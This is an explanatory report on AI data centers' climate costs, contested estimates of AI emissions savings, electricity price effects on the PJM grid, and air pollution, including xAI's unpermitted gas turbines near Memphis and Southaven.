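Adding up losses in dollars also makes poor people's losses look smaller. EPA estimates what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying, which comes to about $10 million for each death prevented in the United States. For other countries, it scales this amount to average income. In a country with a tenth of America's income, ten deaths therefore add about as much to the social cost of carbon as one American death. EPA does not claim that some lives matter less, but an AI company that compares its profits with the total is using a figure that is lower because poor people can afford to pay less.

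Some economists correct for this with equity weights, which count a dollar lost by a poorer person more heavily. The Ramsey formula already does this when it compares richer people in the future with poorer people today. With EPA's central value for *η*, a dollar lost by someone with a tenth of another person's income would count about 17 times as much. EPA applies this weighting between years but not between countries.

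Counting deaths avoids the problem. *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021), by the economist Daniel Bressler, estimated that every 4,434 tonnes emitted in 2020 would cause one extra death from heat or cold by 2100. At that rate, running the 100-megawatt site for a year would cause about 67 deaths, and data centers' emissions in 2035 would cause about 79,000.

Those numbers are probably too high for current conditions, because Bressler's main scenario has about 4°C of warming by 2100. In a cooler scenario the number of deaths fell by about half, and the low end of his range included no extra deaths. Even so, judging by his central estimate, Broome's figure of four hours of life lost per tonne may be too low. At Broome's rate, 136 years of life are lost for each year the site runs, which is only two years for each of the 67 people.

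### If AI makes later people richer

AI could also lower the calculated cost of its own emissions by speeding up economic growth, which would raise *g* in the Ramsey formula and therefore the discount rate. If AI made the world 25% richer in 2100 than it would otherwise have been, the same boost as in Sterman's growth scenario, a dollar lost that year would count for 24% less under EPA's central value for *η*. An AI company could then argue that its product makes the damage from its data centers matter less. This is an inference from the formula, not an estimate by EPA or the IEA.

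Most of the reduction disappears if damage also grows as people get richer. Richer people own more that a flood can destroy and will pay more to avoid an early death. In EPA's models, climate damage is about 0.9% higher for every 1% that people are richer. A world that is 25% richer would therefore suffer about 23% more damage in dollars, and the present cost of a tonne would fall by only about 7%. Faster growth also brings extra warming, which could cancel that remaining fall. With Nordhaus's *η* of 2, the fall would be about 21%, so the argument is stronger for people who accept his choice.

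Uncertainty about AI weakens the argument further. Suppose there is an even chance that the right discount rate for the next century is 2%, because AI disappoints, or 5%, because it transforms the economy. The present value of $1,000 of damage in 100 years is $138 at 2% and $8 at 5%, so the damage should count as $73, the average of the two. Discounting at the average rate of 3.5% would wrongly give $32. Most of the $73 comes from the future in which AI disappoints, because people in that future are poorer and would miss the money more.

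The argument is weakest when the people who gain from AI are not the people harmed by its emissions. The IEA expects AI's boost to growth to be concentrated in rich countries, above all the United States, though poorer countries would gain something. EPA's formula gives less weight to a loss when people are richer, because they would miss the money less, but each run of its model uses one growth rate for the whole world. If a farmer in Bangladesh loses $100 in 2100 and AI has done nothing for the farmer's income, the formula still gives the loss 24% less weight because people elsewhere have become richer.

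If each region had its own growth rate, the farmer's loss would keep its full weight. EPA says this is possible in theory but knows of no study with suitable regional values. National or regional averages would also be too coarse if software firms prospered while farms failed in the same country. But if AI raised incomes in the places that warming hurts most, it would be fair to discount future losses there somewhat, and people there could better afford air conditioning and flood defenses.

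Economists sometimes defend a single global discount rate by arguing that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. At a 2% return, $138 invested now would pay for $1,000 of damage in a century. But EPA acknowledges that nothing guarantees anyone will set the money aside. An AI company that wants to count faster growth in its favor would have a much better case if it put some of the proceeds into a fund for the people its emissions harm.

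## Whether AI's emissions savings are large enough

The IEA expects all data centers together to emit about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035. The best-known estimates of what AI could save in the rest of the economy range from about one billion tonnes a year to more than five billion. By these figures, AI could save far less than estimated and still save more than it emits. But nobody has measured savings anywhere near this large. Researchers and consultants took results from small trials, or their own judgment of what AI might do, and estimated the effect if much of the world adopted it.

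### The main estimates

The IEA's 2025 estimate covers only existing AI applications. It puts their possible savings at 1,400 million tonnes in 2035, or around 5% of energy-related emissions, as Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025) reports. In the agency's examples, each use saves a modest amount. Better control of heating and cooling saves around 10% of the energy, better routes and driving make vehicles 5 to 10% more efficient, and a better fuel mix improves a cement plant's efficiency by a little over 2%. In modeling the savings, the agency assumes that companies and households adopt these uses widely, but it doesn't predict that they will.

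That assumption matters a lot. Suppose AI saves 10% of the energy that heats and cools a building. If half of all buildings have equipment that AI can control, and half of those buildings' owners use AI, the saving across all buildings is 2.5%. If people then keep their rooms a little warmer in winter because heating costs less, the saving might fall to 2%.

In 2026 the agency estimated energy savings instead of emissions savings. In the full IEA report behind Kauf's presentation, it estimated that AI could save 13.5 exajoules a year by 2035, including 8 in industry. That is 3% of the around 450 exajoules the world's consumers now use each year. The agency relied on well-documented uses of AI but again assumed that the barriers to wider adoption disappear. If carbon dioxide emissions also fell by 3% from their current level of about 35,000 million tonnes, the saving would be 1,050 million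 tonnes.

Stern and colleagues used a different method to reach their much higher figure of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes. They assumed that a new product spreads slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as the market fills up. In their model, how far it has spread depends on how affordable, attractive and easy to get it is. They rated each product on all three, using a five-color scale from dark red to dark green, and drew on expert opinion to weight the ratings. They then converted the combined score into a market share. They rated the same products for 2035 with and without help from AI, and treated the difference in market share as AI's contribution.

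The curves are based on the history of similar technologies, so they have some evidence behind them, but AI's effect on the ratings is the researchers' judgment. If they assume that AI will make meat substitutes tastier, the model gives those substitutes a larger market share, but they can't use the model to test whether AI will improve the taste. Without AI's help, the researchers expect substitutes to take 8 to 14% of the meat and dairy market by 2035. In their most ambitious case, AI raises that to 27 to 50%, and the upper figure would be an extraordinary change in what people eat within nine years.

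The power sector contributes 1.8 billion tonnes at both ends of the range. That figure assumes AI raises the output of solar panels and wind turbines by up to 20%, mainly through better forecasting and grid management. But forecasting mostly helps operators use electricity they would otherwise waste because the grid can't take it. To gain 20% this way, they would have to be wasting about a sixth of their potential output now. AI can also get a bit more from a wind farm by adjusting the turbines, and waste will probably grow as grids add solar power. Even so, 20% looks like an upper limit, so the low estimate should assume a smaller gain.

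If the gain were 5% and the power saving shrank proportionally, that saving would be 0.45 billion tonnes. Adding the 0.5 billion that Stern and colleagues expect from cars, and nothing from meat substitutes, would give about 1 billion tonnes, close to the IEA's estimates. The two groups therefore disagree largely because of Stern and colleagues' optimistic assumptions about power and meat substitutes. Outsiders can't easily examine these assumptions in detail, because the data are not public and are held by Systemiq, the consultancy where six of the eight authors work.

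Gore's date of 2030 for this result is five years too early, but his range of 6 to 9% is about right. The three sectors in the article emitted 27.2 billion tonnes in 2023, roughly half the world total, so savings of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes would be 6 to 10% of world emissions. In his interview with Borenstein and McDermott, Gore credited the savings to more efficient use of materials and energy, but more than half of the highest estimate comes from people eating less meat and dairy.

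He may have been mixing up two claims, since Google has promoted a similar figure for 2030. In November 2023, the Google blog post *Accelerating climate action with AI* (Matias and Brandt, 2023) announced that AI could cut global emissions by 5 to 10%. The supporting report from Google and the consulting firm BCG, *Accelerating Climate Action with AI* (Dannouni, Deutscher and colleagues, 2023), took the figure from a 2021 BCG study. Joshi traced the references and found that BCG had extrapolated from its "experience with clients". Google was still using the figure in April 2025, in policy proposals for the European Union.

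Clients who hire a consultant to cut their emissions are not typical companies, so their results are weak evidence of what farms or steelworks that never hired one could achieve. Dannouni and colleagues also define AI broadly enough to include advanced statistics, so some of the savings need no AI in the usual sense. They support the estimate with surveys, including one in which 87% of executives called AI helpful against climate change, but those surveys record opinions rather than measured savings. Stern and colleagues also criticize the Google report because it was not peer-reviewed, doesn't fully disclose its methods, and comes from people who sell AI.

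| Estimate | Possible saving, million tonnes a year | How its authors reached it | Share needed to match 350 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, 2025 | 1,400 in 2035 | Modeled savings, assumed adoption | 25% |
| IEA, 2026 | About 1,050 in 2035 (converted from 13.5 exajoules) | Documented uses, assumed adoption | 33% |
| Stern and colleagues | 3,200 to 5,400 in 2035 | Modeled adoption, with AI's effect on products assumed | 6 to 11% |
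| Dannouni and colleagues | 2,600 to 5,300 in 2030 | Extrapolated from consulting work | 7 to 13% |

The last column depends on how much data centers emit. IEA researchers writing in RiEnergia, an Italian energy magazine, estimate that data centers will emit up to 500 million tonnes in 2035 if AI spreads rapidly. Offsetting that would take 36% of the potential savings in the IEA's 2025 estimate, or 48% of those in its 2026 estimate. Stern and colleagues allow for as much as 1,600 million tonnes, half their lowest estimate of the savings.

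But the 350 million tonnes include emissions from email, video and everything else that data centers do. The IEA expects AI-focused data centers to triple their electricity use by 2030, which would bring them to about half of all data center use. If AI also causes half of data center emissions in 2035, it would have to achieve only 13% of the 2025 potential, or 17% of the 2026 potential, to offset its share. Those targets are not demanding if AI has to offset only its own emissions.

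### What trials have measured

The best evidence comes from cooling. In 2016 DeepMind reported that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling at a Google data center by up to 40%. When DeepMind and Google later tested a similar system with the building-controls company Trane, they measured savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at another, close to the IEA's figure of around 10%. These were live tests against the normal controls, so the savings are real, but cooling is only part of a building's energy use. At a modern Google data center, where all overhead accounts for 8% of the energy used per prompt, even a 40% cut in that overhead would save only about 3% of the site's electricity.

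DeepMind's forecasts let Google promise in advance when its wind power would arrive, which made the power about 20% more valuable than it would have been without such promises. Other wind farms already made these promises using ordinary weather forecasts, so the gain over normal practice was probably smaller.

Another trial aimed to reduce contrails, the thin, heat-trapping clouds that aircraft leave behind. In 2023 Google and American Airlines reported on 70 test flights whose pilots used AI predictions to avoid air where contrails form. Satellite images showed 54% less contrail than on comparable flights. The flights that changed altitude burned about 2% more fuel. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small. Estimates in tonnes of carbon dioxide leave out this kind of saving, because avoiding a contrail reduces warming while slightly raising carbon dioxide emissions.

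Google also suggests better timings for traffic lights, and says this could cut emissions at busy junctions by up to 10%. It bases this estimate on how often cars stop, not on measured exhaust emissions. Faster roads can also attract more drivers, whose emissions might offset part of the saving within a few years.

The IEA estimates that existing AI tools can lower energy costs by 3 to 10 percentage points in sectors such as steel and aluminum. Software can spot defects earlier, so a factory wastes less material, or adjust many machines together instead of one at a time. The savings are more plausible because the tools are quick to install and soon pay for themselves, which gives factory owners a financial reason to use them. The same incentive would have led some owners to make similar savings with ordinary automation, so AI should get credit only for the additional savings.

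Each of these systems is specialized to predict one thing, recognize images or control one kind of equipment, and none depends on a large language model. According to the IEA, language models are starting to help researchers and grid operators search technical documents and data, but faster searches do not in themselves cut emissions. The agency also says that most successes with AI in the energy sector have been individual cases, and few companies have used it across a whole system. AI can clearly save energy at particular sites. The same tools could plausibly cut emissions by hundreds of millions of tonnes a year, but this is unproven.

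### Joshi's audit of the claims

In September and October 2025, Joshi checked the support for 154 claims, found in eight sources, that some use of AI would reduce emissions. Only 26% cited published academic research. Another 29% cited companies' own reports or websites, 8% cited news media, campaign groups, public bodies or unpublished papers, and 36% cited nothing.

Some of the references in the IEA's 2025 report were very poor. To support a claim that AI can avoid up to half of construction waste, the report cited the website of a cost-estimating firm, where Joshi found no evidence for it. For a claim that AI had cut fuel use by 5% across Carnival's cruise ships, it cited a maritime website that named no human authors. The poor sourcing makes the individual savings rates less trustworthy, though it doesn't show that the IEA's total is wrong.

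Google's claim about solar power illustrates the problem with additionality. Google reported that its rooftop mapping tool helped partners avoid 6 million tonnes of emissions in 2024, about 6,000 times what running the tool emitted. Joshi noticed from the footnotes that this figure included the savings from all the solar panels whose installers had used the tool, though most of those homeowners might have bought panels anyway. Google could have made a good case without exaggerating, because even if the tool was the deciding factor for only 1% of the savings, it prevented 60,000 tonnes, or 60 times its own emissions.

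Joshi classified 150 of the 154 claims as about what he calls traditional AI. The other four came from a guide that Microsoft published in 2023. One of them, under a heading about helping people who work on sustainability, was that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot made programmers up to 55% faster. That figure doesn't measure emissions, and the programmers could use the extra time for anything.

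However, his division between the two kinds of AI favors his argument. He put language models trained for a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot that uses only climate reports, in the traditional group, along with 17 claims that were too vague to classify more precisely. The IEA also points out that the two kinds of AI share techniques. The transformer, the design behind chatbots, has improved predictions of how new materials will behave, and methods from image generators now help robots recognize objects.

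The sample has limits too. Five of the eight sources came from Microsoft or Google, two were chapters of the same IEA report, and the last was Stern's article. Joshi left out *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning*, a long academic survey from 2019, because it didn't claim that AI's benefits would exceed its harms. This fit his purpose but removed a major scientific source. He also counted each claim once, whether it concerned a single company or a billion tonnes of emissions, and didn't examine the models behind the large totals.

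In *NEW REPORT*, Joshi (2026) lists its supporters as Beyond Fossil Fuels, Stand.earth, Climate Action Against Disinformation, Friends of the Earth U.S., the Green Screen Coalition and the Green Web Foundation. All of them campaign on climate or technology, or fund people who do. Joshi published his data, so readers can check his coding for bias. He makes at least one mistake that favors his case: he describes Stern's result as a 36% reduction in global emissions, which would be implausibly large. Stern and colleagues wrote that AI could close 36% of the gap between the current emissions path and a much more ambitious one in the three sectors they studied.

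Joshi shows that the companies making the largest claims have seldom tried to prove them. His evidence doesn't fully support his conclusion that the claim of a net benefit "lacks any credible basis", because a poorly sourced claim may still be true, and he accepts that some of the examples rest on real measurements.

His report also reproduces scenarios for 2030 by Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment, in which generative AI uses six to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI. If AI as a whole emitted 175 million tonnes in 2035 and that ratio still held, traditional AI would emit 12 to 25 million. It would offset that by achieving 1 to 2% of the IEA's 1,400 million tonnes of potential savings. Traditional AI will therefore almost certainly save more than it emits, even if adoption is very disappointing. Generative AI needs much larger savings to offset its emissions,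 and it has produced little of those savings so far.

### Why companies are slow to adopt it

When the IEA asked energy companies what stopped them from using more AI, the most common answer was that their staff lacked digital skills. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of AI specialists in utilities, mining, oil and gas was 40% lower than in industries such as finance, education and technology. Companies can hire consultants instead, but AI consultants often don't understand energy markets or regulation.

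Much of the equipment isn't ready for AI either. Only about 43% of the world's electricity meters and 10 to 15% of gas meters are smart, and a little over a quarter of cars have a digital connection. An AI system can't adjust a boiler that has no sensor or remote control, so the owner has to buy those first. Data are another obstacle, because grid operators keep information about faults and demand in old, separate systems, and security rules often prevent them from sharing it.

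The way regulators set utilities' earnings can also discourage them from using software to get more out of existing power lines. In many places, a utility earns a fixed return on what it invests in physical assets. Suppose a power line is congested, and the utility can either build a second line for $100 million or buy software for $5 million that lets the first one carry more. At a permitted return of 8%, the new line earns shareholders $8 million a year at first, and less as the line ages. The software may earn them almost nothing, because regulators often treat it as a running cost. Customers would be better off with the software, but the utility has a financial reason to build the line.

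Governments could remove some of these barriers fairly cheaply by changing how utilities earn money, requiring common data formats and paying for training. Policies to promote AI in energy cover less than half of the world's energy demand. The IEA expects that without such changes, AI will remain confined to small pilot projects. A quarter of the potential savings would be easy to reach if everyone were adopting AI, but hard to reach if it stays in pilots.

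### Batteries, materials and fusion

Neither the IEA's figures nor the Google estimate includes breakthroughs, so supporters of AI can fairly say that these totals leave out what could be its largest contribution. Caleb Max, who heads the National Artificial Intelligence Association, an industry group, told Borenstein and McDermott that AI will "unlock numerous currently unknown advances" that address climate change. He may be right, but nobody can estimate the savings from unknown advances, so companies can't include them in their carbon accounts.

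AI has already made the search for new materials much faster. In work announced in January 2024, Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used it to narrow 32 million possible battery materials to 18. Within months, the researchers had made one of them and built small working batteries with it. A car battery also has to survive thousands of charges, be safe in a crash and cost no more than those on sale, and a manufacturer has to build a factory to make it. Testing how a battery ages takes a long time, even when AI finds the material quickly.

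Fusion has a similar problem. In 2022 DeepMind and Swiss researchers showed that AI could control the magnets that hold very hot gas in place inside an experimental reactor. This would be useful in a future power plant, but the plant would also need walls that survive years of radiation and a reliable supply of fuel. For carbon capture, AI can suggest materials that absorb carbon dioxide, but much of the cost comes from the energy needed to release the gas again and the equipment that handles it. In all these fields, AI has sped up one part of the work, and the rest takes place in laboratories and factories.

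Faster discovery may therefore just move the bottleneck to testing. Ten times as many ideas for batteries won't produce ten times as many batteries if laboratories can't test more of them. Automated laboratories could relieve the bottleneck, and investment in this area is growing. Venture capital for AI in industrial innovation nearly doubled in 2025, according to the IEA. Investment in AI for energy has been much weaker, with AI-focused firms receiving only 2% of energy start-up funding, according to the IEA researchers in RiEnergia.

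AI may make batteries cheaper sooner by improving factories than by finding new chemistries. The IEA attributes about half of the cost gap between European and Chinese batteries to more efficient production in China, where manufacturers use more advanced automation. If AI helped European factories catch up, electric cars could become cheaper. That could reduce emissions by 2035, which is probably too early for fusion reactors to do so.

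### AI in oil and gas

Oil companies use the same kinds of AI to produce more fuel. In 2019 ExxonMobil announced that Microsoft's cloud computing and machine learning could help it raise output in the Permian Basin, a large American oil field, by as much as 50,000 barrels a day by 2025. Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If all of the extra output were oil, burning it would release about 8 million tonnes a year, roughly the emissions of 26 of the 100-megawatt sites in the earlier example.

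That figure deserves the same suspicion as the climate claims, because it was a company's forecast of the maximum for its own project. If half the oil only replaced other producers' oil, the net increase would be about 4 million tonnes a year, which is still a lot for one contract with one customer.

The industry can reply that it also uses AI to find methane leaks. By EPA's values for 2035, a tonne of methane does about 11 times as much damage as a tonne of carbon dioxide. To make up for 4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, an oil company would have to prevent roughly 350,000 tonnes of methane emissions a year from leaks it wouldn't have found otherwise. That isn't impossible for a large producer. But laws in some countries already require companies to look for leaks, and repairs they would have had to make anyway can't be credited to AI.

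For the whole industry, Holly and Will Alpine's estimate is still the best available. Even at the low end of their estimate, AI raises energy emissions by about 1%, or around 350 million tonnes, which is as much as all data centers may emit in 2035. Their model already accounts for AI's help to clean energy producers, so subtracting the whole amount from the IEA's savings would be wrong. The estimate also depends heavily on how much more productive AI makes oil companies, which nobody outside those companies can observe. The evidence for an increase is good, but its size is very uncertain.

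### What faster growth adds

AI could also raise emissions by making the economy grow faster. People who earn more tend to drive further, buy more goods and heat larger homes. To estimate the size of this effect, the IEA began with work by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. The OECD used experiments on how much faster people do particular tasks with AI, worked out how common those tasks are in each industry, and traced the effects through trade between countries. In the version the IEA used, AI makes the world economy 1.3 to 3.8% larger in 2035 than it would otherwise be.

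The IEA then ran its energy models for each major economy with the higher incomes. Energy demand rose by 0.9 to 2.6%, or 6 to 19 exajoules, which is about what Britain uses in a year at the low end and what Japan uses at the high end. Demand rose by less than income because most of the growth was in services and in rich countries, where people already have cars and heating and spend much of any extra income on other things.

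The IEA's summary of the same report gives the increase in energy demand as 1 to 4%. That looks more like the range for economic growth, rounded to whole numbers, so the detailed chapter's range is more reliable.

If emissions rise in proportion to energy demand, an increase of 0.9 to 2.6% would add 315 to 910 million tonnes a year to today's level of about 35,000 million tonnes. The table compares this increase with the IEA's 2026 savings, assuming that companies and households achieve all of them.

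| Change in annual emissions, 2035 | Lower growth, million tonnes | Higher growth, million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Savings from AI, fully realized | −1,050 | −1,050 |
| Data centers | +350 | +350 |
| Faster economic growth | +315 | +910 |
| Total | −385 | +210 |

With lower growth, AI has to realize 63% of its potential savings to break even, about twice the share needed when only data centers are counted. With higher growth, even the full potential isn't enough. Using the IEA's 2025 estimate of 1,400 million tonnes lowers the break-even shares to 48% and 90%. These calculations are rough, and they leave out cheaper oil and gas, as well as rebound effects such as people giving up buses and trains for self-driving cars. Stern and colleagues expect AI to cut 400 million tonnes a year by getting people to share vehicles, but self-driving cars could easily have the opposite effect.

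Stern's lowest estimate of the savings is more than twice the combined emissions from data centers and the higher growth. Whether AI reduces overall emissions by 2035 therefore depends largely on whether his assumptions about solar output and meat substitutes are closer to the truth than the IEA's more cautious list of existing uses. The IEA's list has better evidence behind it. On that evidence, AI could produce a net saving only if adoption goes far better than it has so far and the economic boost is fairly small.

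The emissions from growth also depend on the source of the additional energy. The IEA finds that energy policy and technology affect demand much more than an AI boom would. If wind, solar and nuclear power met most of the extra demand in 2035, the higher-growth case could produce a net emissions saving without any improvement in AI.

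## Who pays now: electricity bills, air pollution and water

Most of the climate damage from a data center's emissions will come decades from now, but its neighbors breathe exhaust from its generators as soon as the generators start running. People who share its grid may pay higher bills before the data center opens.

### How a data center raises or lowers other people's bills

Much of an electricity bill pays for power plants and lines that cost about the same however much electricity customers use. Suppose a utility has $1 billion a year of these fixed costs and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so it must recover $100 on each. A data center then plans to buy another million megawatt-hours a year. If the existing plants and lines can serve it, the fixed cost falls to $91 per megawatt-hour for everyone. If the utility has to spend another $200 million a year on new ones and shares the cost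 equally, it rises to $109. If the utility builds them but the data center never opens, the original customers pay $120.

The first outcome used to be common. In 2025, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle compared US states from 2019 to 2024. After adjusting for inflation, average electricity prices tended to fall in states where electricity use grew and rise where it shrank. This doesn't prove that growth lowered bills, because cheap power attracts data centers, and a state's average price can fall when more of its power goes to large customers, who pay less per unit than households. But growth does spread fixed costs over more electricity, and many grids had spare capacity in those years.

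Virginia has more data centers than any other state. In 2024 the state legislature's research commission found that data centers were paying their share of costs under existing rates, but it expected further growth to raise household bills because utilities would have to build so much to meet demand.

### Capacity costs on the largest US grid

The strongest evidence of higher costs comes from PJM, the largest US grid operator, which serves about 66 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. Besides buying electricity, PJM pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. It sets these payments by auction, and every winning plant receives the same price.

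PJM's capacity price was $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). It rose to $269.92 for the following year and has been above $320 in every auction since. In July 2026 it reached the $325 limit that PJM had set in coordination with state governors (PJM, 2026). For a household that needs 3 kilowatts of capacity, the rise from $28.92 to $325 increases the annual cost from about $32 to $356.

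*Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM's independent market monitor attributes $6.3 billion of the July auction's $16.4 billion cost, or 38%, to data centers. For the last four auctions combined, the monitor attributes $29.4 billion, or 46% of the total, to data centers, according to BTW Media.

Data centers use a much smaller share of PJM's electricity than that, but their effect on costs is larger because the auction has a single price. Suppose a grid needs 100,000 megawatts at $100 per megawatt per day, and data centers add 5,000 megawatts, which pushes the price to $300. The data centers pay $1.5 million a day, but everyone else's daily payments rise from $10 million to $30 million.

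Much of that increase is a pecuniary effect, since the money goes to the owners of existing power plants. High prices are supposed to lead companies to build more plants, which would bring prices down again, but so far they have led to little new supply. New Jersey's investigators found that investors are wary because they can't tell how much data center demand will appear or how PJM will change its rules. Even after counting capacity from outside the auction, PJM is 6,831 megawatts short of what it says it needs for a reliable supply in the year starting in June 2028.

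Consumers are also paying for data centers that may never be built. In the auction before July's, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centers, including about $6.2 billion for ones not yet built, Utility Dive reported. In November 2026 the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone December's auction until it had removed data centers from its demand forecast, warning that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

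The monitor's figures compare each auction with a hypothetical one without data centers, so they are less certain than they look. Without data centers, some old plants would probably have closed, which would have raised the price slightly. PJM also points out that the auction total isn't what customers pay, because some utilities own power plants or have separate contracts. But the monitor calculates that one auction in 2025 would have cost $3.2 billion more without the price cap (Utility Dive).

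Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, think PJM itself is mainly to blame. They rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, offers the rebuilt model only to paying clients, so the estimate is hard for others to check. Even if it is right, data centers may still share the blame, because a badly designed auction can turn a modest rise in demand into an enormous rise in price. Most people on the grid had no part in either the auction's design or the new demand.

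Capacity is only part of the cost of power. By August 2026, PJM's total wholesale costs for the year had risen 46% to $56.7 billion, and data centers accounted for 9% of that total, according to Howland's *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs so far* (2026). That share is about $5 billion, while total costs rose by about $18 billion. Most of the increase therefore seems to have had other causes, so AI is probably not the only reason a household's bill in Ohio or New Jersey has jumped.

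### Lines and plants for one customer

The capacity figures leave out the cost of new power lines. A line to a single data center often counts as part of the shared network, so all customers pay for it. The Union of Concerned Scientists estimated in 2025 that customers in seven PJM states would pay more than $4 billion for connections approved in 2024. Consumer advocates from five states say a recent federal order on large customers doesn't settle who pays for such upgrades (Howland (2026), in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*).

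These are real costs, whereas much of the rise in capacity prices is a pecuniary effect. In Louisiana, the utility Entergy promised that its other customers wouldn't pay for the infrastructure serving Meta's giant campus, but it has since backed away from that promise (Harress, 2026, *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*).

The Berkeley and Brattle finding doesn't contradict this, because its data end in 2024 and PJM's customers only began paying the higher capacity prices in June 2025. More importantly, PJM has run out of the spare plants and lines that let a grid add a large customer cheaply, so it has to build more. A data center might still lower bills for customers of a small rural utility with an underused coal plant, though running the plant more would worsen their air pollution.

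### How the pollution harms people

Burning gas, diesel or coal produces nitrogen oxides and fine particles less than 2.5 micrometers across. The particles are small enough to get deep into the lungs, and some pass into the blood. Breathing them for years raises the risk of heart attacks, strokes and lung disease. Nitrogen dioxide irritates the airways and can trigger asthma attacks. In the air, nitrogen oxides also help form ozone and turn into more fine particles, often many hours later and hundreds of kilometers downwind.

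EPA treats fine particles as harmful at any concentration. A power plant can therefore meet every legal limit and still shorten people's lives.

Data centers cause this pollution through the power plants on their grid, onsite turbines, and backup diesel generators. The backup generators are much dirtier per unit of electricity but rarely run. In Virginia in 2023, they emitted about 7% of what their permits allowed, mostly during tests and maintenance.

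### The national health bill

The best-known estimate of the harm comes from Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *Health-Informed Computing*, first titled *The Unpaid Toll* and revised several times since. For each of 14 American grid regions, they calculated data centers' share of electricity use and attributed the same share of the region's power plant pollution to them. They added pollution from the centers' diesel generators, assuming that these emit 10% of what their permits allow. They then entered the totals into COBRA, an EPA model that estimates where the wind carries pollution, how many people it sickens or kills, and the dollar value of that harm.

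The estimate for 2023 is about 430 deaths (range 320 to 546) and $6.7 billion in health costs. Power plants cause nearly all of this harm, and backup generators account for only 32 of the deaths. The health costs come to $47 per American household and equal 44% of what the data centers paid for their electricity. At these rates, the 100-megawatt site in the earlier example would cause about two deaths and $33 million in health costs a year, roughly half its climate damage at EPA's central value.

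For 2028, Han and colleagues project $11.7 billion if data centers grow slowly, or $20.9 billion and about 1,300 deaths if they grow fast. News reports usually quote the higher figure, which is based on American data centers using 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, more than all the world's data centers used in 2025. The lower projection, based on 325 terawatt-hours, is easier to believe.

The method has other weaknesses, most of which Han and colleagues acknowledge. COBRA is a simplified model meant for rough estimates, and its figures for power plant pollution reflect the regulations in force in May 2018. If plants have become cleaner than these figures suggest, the estimate is too high. It could also be too low, because it gives data centers an average share of the pollution even though they are among the reasons old coal plants stay open. The figures also cover all data centers, not just those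 used for AI. The total for 2023 is only 1.3% of the health damage from burning fuel in American power plants, factories and buildings.

Households in the worst-affected county bear about seven times the national average cost. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply data centers across the border in Virginia.

A company could avoid a good deal of harm from air pollution by moving work between its data centers. Han and colleagues simulated this for the 13 American locations of one large technology company, letting each site use up to 1.5 times its usual energy. Sending work to wherever the pollution would do least harm cut the estimated health cost by 26%, and slightly lowered carbon emissions and electricity costs. Closing a power plant often benefits both the climate and air quality, but choosing data centers by carbon emissions alone can make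 the health effects worse. In the simulation, sending work to wherever carbon emissions were lowest raised the health cost by 3%.

### The xAI turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. The grid couldn't supply enough power at first, so the company brought in gas turbines without air permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted as many as 35. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing* recounts how people in Boxtown, a historically Black community nearby, fought the turbines. Short air tests for the city in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured, but they didn't measure ozone. The county later issued a permit for 15 turbines, with strict limits on nitrogen oxides.

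For the larger Colossus 2, also in Memphis, xAI put the turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that it needed no permits. The regulator considered the turbines mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay less than a year. The first arrived that August.

In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI under the Clean Air Act over 27 gas turbines. *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by the NAACP's lawyers at Earthjustice, puts them about 800 meters from homes and 1.6 kilometers from an elementary school. xAI kept adding turbines, and in July emails from regulators showed 59, twice as many as the company had admitted to (Stanciuc 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*).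 Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, puts the number that month at 69, with a total capacity of 1,775 megawatts.

The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting off power to Colossus 2 would threaten national security. The court refused on October 19. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown also refused xAI's own request and ruled that the plant isn't exempt as a "mobile source" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She accepted that the state regulator had told xAI otherwise but said its view didn't bind the court. The ruling lets the lawsuit continue but doesn't impose a penalty yet. Penalties could reach $124,426 a day for each violation.

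The turbines are still there. The company said in July that removing them all would take a year (Campbell (2026), in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). A permanent gas plant, which has a permit, will replace them at the same site.

### What the satellites measured

No official monitor for nitrogen dioxide stands within 25 kilometers of the turbines, so *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers in Hong Kong, used satellite data. It compared nitrogen dioxide levels above the site with levels 10 to 20 kilometers away, on the same days and at the same hours in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Between April and July 2026, nitrogen dioxide within 5 kilometers of the turbines rose by about half. No other place among the 656 American urban locations in the study had shown such an unusual rise in any year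 since 2020.

The evidence that the turbines caused the rise is strong. The rise grew as the company added turbines, extended downwind of them, and was largest when weak winds let the exhaust build up. Two nearby power plants would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to produce the same effect. The rise was more than twice as large in August and September as in spring.

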